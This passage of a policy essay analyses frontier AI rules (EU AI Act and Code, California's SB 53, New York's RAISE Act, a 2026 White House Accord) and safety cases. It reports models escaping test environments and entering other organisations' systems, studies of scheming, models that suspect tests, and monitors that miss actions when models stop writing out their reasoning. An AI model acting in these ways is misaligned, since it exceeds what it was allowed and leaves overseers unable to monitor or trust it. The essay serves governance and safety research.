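| Act: "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | A management process, with no stated level of acceptable risk | None that is easy to foresee |
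| Act: ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | An end, with no stated level | Training so cheap that criminals could build a comparable model without stealing one |
| Code: define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" | A management process | Dangers that arise only when many models work together |
| Code: encrypt unreleased models in transit with "at least 256-bit security" and keep the keys on a particular type of security chip | A method | A better way to protect keys |

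The evaluation clause will probably become outdated first, because its two conditions conflict. A test usually becomes standard only after many laboratories have used it for some time, and by then newer models may have made it uninformative. Standard tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could record a better score on such a benchmark for each new model and learn little about whether its models were becoming safer.

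The clause on encryption is the most prescriptive of the five, but a developer can depart from it by using another measure that achieves the same security objective. The Code is even less prescriptive about safety measures. It requires them to be appropriate and to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, then lists examples such as filtering the training data or making the model's written reasoning easier to inspect. If future models solved hard problems without writing down their reasoning, inspecting it would no longer be useful, but the general requirement would still apply.

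Developers also decide how much risk to accept. The Code requires them to set measurable tiers for each risk and explain why a model below a given tier is acceptable, but does not specify how capable a model must be to reach one. Under UL 4600, the imaginary taxi company could likewise choose its own limit on late detections. The difference is that the AI Office can question a developer's choice. It can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

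Some parts of the Code are precise without depending on any technique. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines could stay useful as methods change, although someone still has to establish that the model was involved.

### The late European standards

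The AI Act was meant to work like other European product laws, with harmonised standards supplying the methods. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including letting a draft that had passed an earlier vote skip the final one, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Even on that timetable, the standards would be about a year and a half late, and the Commission would still have to check them and publish the references that give them legal effect.

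These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, not for frontier models as such. The EU has since postponed the duties the standards were supposed to support. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because the methods were missing, the goals in the law were not enough for these companies to proceed on schedule.

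In the meantime, companies can prepare with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but following it does not create a legal presumption that a product complies. The lack of harmonised standards will matter most for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, because their developers need an independent body to check compliance they could otherwise check themselves. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

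Frontier developers can instead rely on the Code, which Article 55 allows "until a harmonised standard is published". The 2023 request did not ask for a standard on general-purpose models. The Code took about ten months to write and was more than two months late. The standards bodies needed over three years, partly because they had to get national delegations to agree and go into more detail. A document that takes three years to write would be a poor place to name techniques for frontier AI, since developers might have abandoned some of those techniques before it was published.

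### California and New York let developers write the rules

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased models, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight.

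This is a management process, and an unusual one, because the developer turns its own choices into rules. SB 53 does not prescribe how developers must test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. But if a developer's published framework promises a particular test before every release, skipping it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can change the promise when a better test becomes available, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

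The arrangement avoids the delays of slow committees, because a company can change its methods without outside approval. It also gives the company a reason to promise little, since it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a commitment to "appropriate evaluations" than a commitment to twelve demanding tests. Competition for a good reputation may encourage companies to promise more. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no minimum quality for the framework.

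New techniques could cause more trouble for another clause, which requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The clause assumes that models arrive in distinct versions. If a model kept learning from its users after release, it might change a great deal without any single update being substantial, and the developer and the state could disagree about when a new report was due. The European duty to report on a model when it goes on the market depends on a similar assumption.

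From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

New York came closer to legislating a pure goal. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It is hard to think of a change in AI techniques that would make this macro-ends requirement obsolete. But courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, with no agreed way to measure the risk.

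Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law follows California's. It replaces the ban on unreasonably risky releases with a requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The New York law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and write further rules, so the state can add detail later without a new statute.

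The amendment made the duties easier to enforce, because it is far easier to show that a company failed to publish or follow its framework than to prove that a model nobody has yet misused is unreasonably dangerous. But a developer that follows a poor framework would now comply, and under the original text it might not have.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The two-page agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump called it morally binding. It commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally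 binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks the controls. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

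Only the clause on hacking sets a goal. It responds to Anthropic's recent report that its Claude models had, in four cases, reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino adds that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The clause works well for a model confined to a test environment, since any outside system is clearly off limits. It will become harder to apply as companies give AI agents broad tasks and let them choose which websites, accounts and tools to use. The developer may then have no definite intention about which systems the agent should enter, so nobody could judge whether a particular login went against it.

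The other three layers are management processes and don't depend on how a model works. A company could replace neural networks altogether and still have an audit team and a board committee. The drawback of this durability is that the internal team and the outside auditor have to establish only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and the monitor catches half, it is operating as intended. The auditor could truthfully report this without mentioning that the monitor misses the other half.

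The Accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
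| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

Each company therefore has to hire its auditor at least a month before the standards for its controls are due. Hiring early could help if the auditor points out gaps while the company is still writing the standards. But an auditor that helps write them will later be checking its own advice. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

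### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended that governments begin with principles, which are broad duties such as keeping AI systems safe and secure. They also recommended that governments have regulators closely watch how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As practice matures, they argued, requirements should probably become more specific, moving toward rules such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol.

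Their case for principles depends on three main assumptions: that the risks of frontier AI are not yet well understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices because they have the models, the staff and the computers. Under these conditions, a regulator that wrote detailed rules would often choose the wrong method, or choose a right one that later became outdated. If one of the assumptions stopped being true, the case would weaken.

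Schuett and colleagues suggested asking, separately for each requirement, how specific it should be at most and who should specify it. They applied these questions to nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, securing models against theft, sharing information with governments and labelling AI-generated material. The answers can differ because some practices are more established than others. Engineers have decades of experience in encrypting files and controlling access to computers, but nobody has comparable experience in testing whether a model would deceive its developer. The European Code fits this advice quite well, since its security measures are specific and its safety requirements are much looser.

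One objection to broad duties is that they let companies judge their own compliance. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, raises it against the Accord, which lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump described this more favourably, telling reporters that the companies understand "that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

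The objection is strong against the Accord and weaker against the European rules. Schuett and colleagues answer that principles should come with close supervision, so that a regulator checks the work too. The AI Office has the legal powers to do this. California's officials receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but SB 53 does not require them to judge whether a framework is adequate. The Accord has no regulator. Governments have thus adopted principles more widely than close supervision, and New Zealand made the same mistake with its building code.

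Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty about AI risks is a reason to pass regulation that helps people study those risks, rather than to wait. A nutrition label is useful even before scientists agree on which ingredients to ban, because it gives them and the public information to examine.

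By that reasoning, California's requirement to publish frameworks and risk summaries has some value even if no official ever judges them. Outside researchers can compare two companies' frameworks, notice that one has dropped a test and ask why, but they can only work with what the companies disclose. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that caused it. SB 53 might not have changed this, since a chatbot's threats are unlikely to count as a critical safety incident if nobody is injured.

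They also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. AI developers could delay the move from principles to rules in the same way, since they can always say that practice is still too immature for specific requirements, and "over time" is not a deadline. The Accord allows a similar delay, because the companies agree that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law one day, without saying under what conditions. Governments could reduce the danger by stating in advance what evidence would lead them to write a rule, for example that several independent groups had used the same test on different models and obtained consistent results.

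### What an auditor can check today

Suppose an experienced auditor visited a frontier developer in December 2026, with full access to its records.

| Text | What the auditor can confirm | What takes expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | The framework and model reports exist and reached the AI Office; incident reports met their deadlines; outside evaluators took part where the Code requires them | Whether the tests could have found the danger and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
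| SB 53 | The published framework covers all ten topics; each new model had its report; staff did what the framework promised | Whether a vague promise was kept |
| RAISE Act | Whether the developer is ready; the duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Whether its draft framework is detailed enough |
| White House Accord | Whether the company has formed its team and hired an auditor, though it has until 31 December | Whether the controls work, once the company has said what they must do |

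The items in the middle column are worth checking, although a developer could pass all of them with a dangerous model. The Nimrod's reviewers could have stopped an unfinished safety case by counting its open hazards, and an AI developer can also fail to run a test it promised.

SB 53 also leaves a gap by not requiring developers to commission independent audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to do so from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing it. Developers must instead describe how they use outside assessors and report how far those assessors were involved in judging a new model, but a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

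The European Code requires outside evaluators unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early (for instance, with a public call lasting 20 working days) and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, since few people can test a frontier model for biological risks and even fewer of them have no ties to a developer. But it also makes the safeguard weakest for the risks that the fewest people are qualified to assess.

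The Accord requires an auditor but, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers might still read a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the omissions are plain from the Accord's text.

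Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and an independent check on the quality of their work. These would be fairly detailed rules, but they would age slowly because they concern the assessors rather than the technology. An assessor who must disclose a contract with the developer in 2026 can follow the same rule in 2036, however much the models have changed.

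Technical skill is harder to specify in a rule. Desai distinguishes evaluators who understand how models behave and how people attack them from assurance professionals who know how to examine a company's controls and records, and argues that neither background qualifies somebody to assess everything. An accountant could confirm that a developer ran its promised test for hacking ability and filed the result, but it would take a technical evaluator to notice that the model had too little time or too few tools to show what it could do. One new service that Desai describes combines an established examination of company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit a field in which models change within months, but they require the developer to pay for expert judgement four times a year.

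## Would a frontier AI safety case survive a change of technique?

The laws and pledges on frontier AI leave a developer's reasoning spread across frameworks, model reports and incident notices. Some researchers want developers to combine it in a safety case for each model, as UL 4600 requires for a driverless vehicle. Reviewers could then judge the whole argument in one place.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds.

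- Inability: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: the model may be capable of it, but the safeguards around the model are strong enough to prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the simplest argument to make, because the developer only has to find out what the model can do. It is also the first to fail as models improve.

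Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommended safety cases both for companies' own policies and for government regulation. They valued the approach's flexibility because models, safeguards and scientific understanding were changing quickly. They thought developers could already write rudimentary cases from their existing safety frameworks, but that cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs.

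Much of the work since then has been sketches, which set out an argument and leave some of the evidence for later. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, helped write one sketch for control and another for a training method based on debates between models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for AI safety, still drew on theoretical sketches for its case study of deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic came closer to a full case in October 2025, when it argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

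### A case that a model can't scheme

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, with test results from real models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Their case has the usual three parts.

- Claim: the model is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use.
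- Argument: to scheme successfully, a model must be able to reason about how to get round oversight (stealth) and about itself and its circumstances (situational awareness). A model that fails tests of these abilities can't scheme well enough to cause severe harm.
- Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models that the researchers tested showed a concerning level of either.

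A reviewer could question whether the tests are at least as easy as scheming in real use. If the tests are harder, a model could fail them and still be dangerous. The argument also assumes that the model does its best on the tests. A low score means little if the model could have scored higher.

The table shows how four technical changes would affect the case.

| Change | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
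|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a new model | May still be true | Stays | Worthless until the developer repeats the tests |
| The same model gets better tools or more time to think | May still be true | Stays | Doubtful, because the tests covered the old arrangement |
| The model often suspects that it is in a test | In doubt | Needs a further step showing that the model did its best | Low scores no longer show inability |
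| The model passes the tests | No longer supported | Replace with control or trustworthiness | High scores now count against safety |

The first change is like the taxi company's new pedestrian detector, in that the developer keeps its reasoning and repeats its tests. The second is easier to miss because the model hasn't changed.

The third change has already happened. In December 2026 AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models often suspect they are in a test. Noticing a test is a kind of situational awareness, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to current models. A developer today may have to replace the inability argument with the claim that its safeguards would stop a scheming model. The main claim, that the model won't cause severe harm, could then stand, but it would rest on a different argument.

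Results from tests of other dangerous abilities also go out of date. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes studies in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such a study takes time to organise, and its result applies to the model the novices used, which the developer may have replaced by the time the researchers finish.

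### When a model stops showing its work

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can have people or another AI model check these steps for signs of dangerous plans, then cite the results as evidence that its safeguards work. According to AISI's December report, this written reasoning has become a weaker guide to what models do, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without it. The institute also says other methods can't yet fully replace it.

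Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous actions. In its tests, the monitor catches 97% when the model writes out its reasoning and 40% when it doesn't. The old model writes out its reasoning in 98% of hard tasks, so the monitor catches about 96% overall. A new model does so in only 60% of hard tasks, and the overall rate falls to 74%:

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 40% = 74%

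The claim is now false, even though the monitor hasn't changed and both of its detection rates were correct. The developer could have anticipated this by measuring how often the model solves hard tasks without written reasoning. On these figures, the claim fails once that rate rises above about 3.5%.

The loss would affect several parts of a safety case at once. AISI's earlier report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and covers three uses of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If a developer relies on written reasoning for all three, its safety case may seem to have three separate supports when it has only one. The British air traffic rule SW01 called for a second, independent argument where the risk was most serious. For a frontier model, a second argument would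 be independent only if it still held when the written reasoning was missing or misleading.

### Counting compute

A government that requires safety cases also has to decide which models need one. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and using it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability.

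A training-compute threshold works only as long as more training compute is the main way to make models more capable. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were relying on this assumption just as developers were turning to other methods. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and on letting models reason for longer before answering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pretraining tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while reinforcement learning greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming. California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a training threshold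 can't include the compute a model later uses to answer questions.

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024, an equally able model would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and would fall outside California's definition despite being just as dangerous.

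Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that this has probably happened to some of its own models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. One participant said the company had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another pointed out that the largest models could still have used more. If California counts operations the way Anthropic does, most of that year's Claude models aren't frontier models under SB 53.

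Europe's lower threshold would still cover any model that took more than a tenth of that amount. Lowering California's threshold to match would restore coverage for a time, but it would also apply to more small developers as training became cheaper. An outdated threshold can do more damage than an outdated test, because the developer of a model below the threshold may not have to justify the model's safety at all.

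### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

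log-perplexity = −(log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ N

where n = N. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this power, if the logarithms are natural ones. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and below about 2.2. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

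Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

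A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute because it counts improvements in pretraining efficiency. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, its compute may stay the same, but its model's perplexity will fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

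However, the score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total of 100 before dividing by N. The first model splits the passage into 125 tokens and scores 0.80, while the second splits it into 150 and scores 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but developers would also have to use the same text.

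The larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although training after pretraining made the models far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so perplexity would have been a better guide in 2026 than in earlier years.

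Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer near the limit could game it by making its model look worse at predicting text than it was.

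In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, by comparing models that anyone can download on an index that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if a limit led developers to put all their effort into the methods it didn't cover.

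These objections are stronger against a numerical limit used to decide whether a model is safe than against one used to decide when a developer must stop and justify continuing. Pachocki mostly proposes the second kind. His proposal includes common norms for evaluating models and for having experts attack their safety cases. A developer that reached the limit would still need a convincing argument for continuing. The limit would also have to be revised regularly and supplemented with other measurements to catch progress it missed.

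### What carries over from vehicles

Carlan worked on a safety case framework for autonomous vehicles and later applied the same methods to frontier AI with several co-authors. Their paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), combines the safety performance indicators of UL 4600 with software that helps developers find the parts of a case that need revision. They demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

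A developer could use this approach to give each piece of evidence an expiry condition, agreed before anyone has a reason to dispute it. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Evidence | Expires when | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores on tests of a dangerous ability | The model, its tools or its time to think changes | Best score that outside testers have achieved |
| Good behaviour in tests | The model often suspects a test | Share of tests in which it shows suspicion |
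| Harmless written reasoning | The model solves too many hard tasks without it | Share of hard tasks solved without written steps |

If testers detect suspicion by reading the model's reasoning, the second indicator may improve merely because the model writes less down. As with the taxis, developers need to check an indicator against another source.

Independent review also survives a change of technique, and California has begun to build a system for it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. The state has since passed one law on independent organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting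 even stronger* (2026), state officials also recommended on 18 November 2026 that the state set minimum standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Frontier AI also lacks other conditions that help with vehicles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. It proposes a reusable template with defined types of claim, argument and evidence. The template could make cases easier to compare, but it can't fill gaps in what is known about the systems.

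Human drivers crash often enough for a self-driving taxi company to compare its record with theirs, and the company can also count late detections per 10,000 encounters. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophes caused by AI. California's officials refer to dozens of recent incidents, something like near misses, in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. To turn these into a rate, developers would also have to report how many times their models ran in similar conditions without escaping.

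Vehicle engineers also have a long, if incomplete, list of hazards. The European Code names only four risks that every frontier developer must consider, and developers don't know what their next models will be able to do. More abilities are expected at lower perplexities, and Pachocki admits that "we may not be testing for them today". A developer can't argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of.

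The operating area is the hardest condition to reproduce. The taxi company can keep its cars in one district, below 50 kilometres an hour, and test them for those conditions. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one customer and manage servers for another. Its developer can narrow its uses by making it refuse some requests, withholding some tools or limiting access to customers it has checked. Each restriction makes the safety case easier to write but the model less useful. If the developer lets people download the model, it can no longer enforce these restrictions.

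### Do safety cases promise too much?

Some critics doubt that developers can write convincing safety cases for very powerful models. Greenblatt (2025) makes this objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. Such a case would have to show that a model was extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. If very powerful models arrive within a few years, the science needed to show this may not exist in time.

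OpenAI's scores illustrate how little theory developers have to work with. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Frontier developers mostly have to build a model and then test it, whereas an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail while still designing it. The safety case therefore can't be finished by the time the developer decides to train the model, even though some of the danger may begin during training.

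Buhl and colleagues concede that the opaque workings and open-ended uses of frontier models make harm hard to predict, and that advanced abilities could make adequate cases extremely difficult to produce. They propose starting with the rudimentary cases that are possible now, while researchers work on the missing arguments and on when developers should update a case after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also favours improving the method, by drawing on theory and practice from industries that already depend on safety assurance.

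Supporters can also answer that a failed attempt is useful, because a developer who tries and fails to write a safety case learns that it doesn't know whether its model is safe. A checklist might hide this, because the developer could complete every item and still not know. But a company that has spent billions on a model has strong reasons to lower its standard of proof rather than admit failure. Reviewers can also let an unfinished case through, as they did with the Nimrod.

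The answer is therefore convincing only if somebody outside the company can reject the safety case and delay the model. California's officials have recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That would help with a model already causing harm, but a developer's lack of a convincing argument for its next model would not necessarily count as an emergency.
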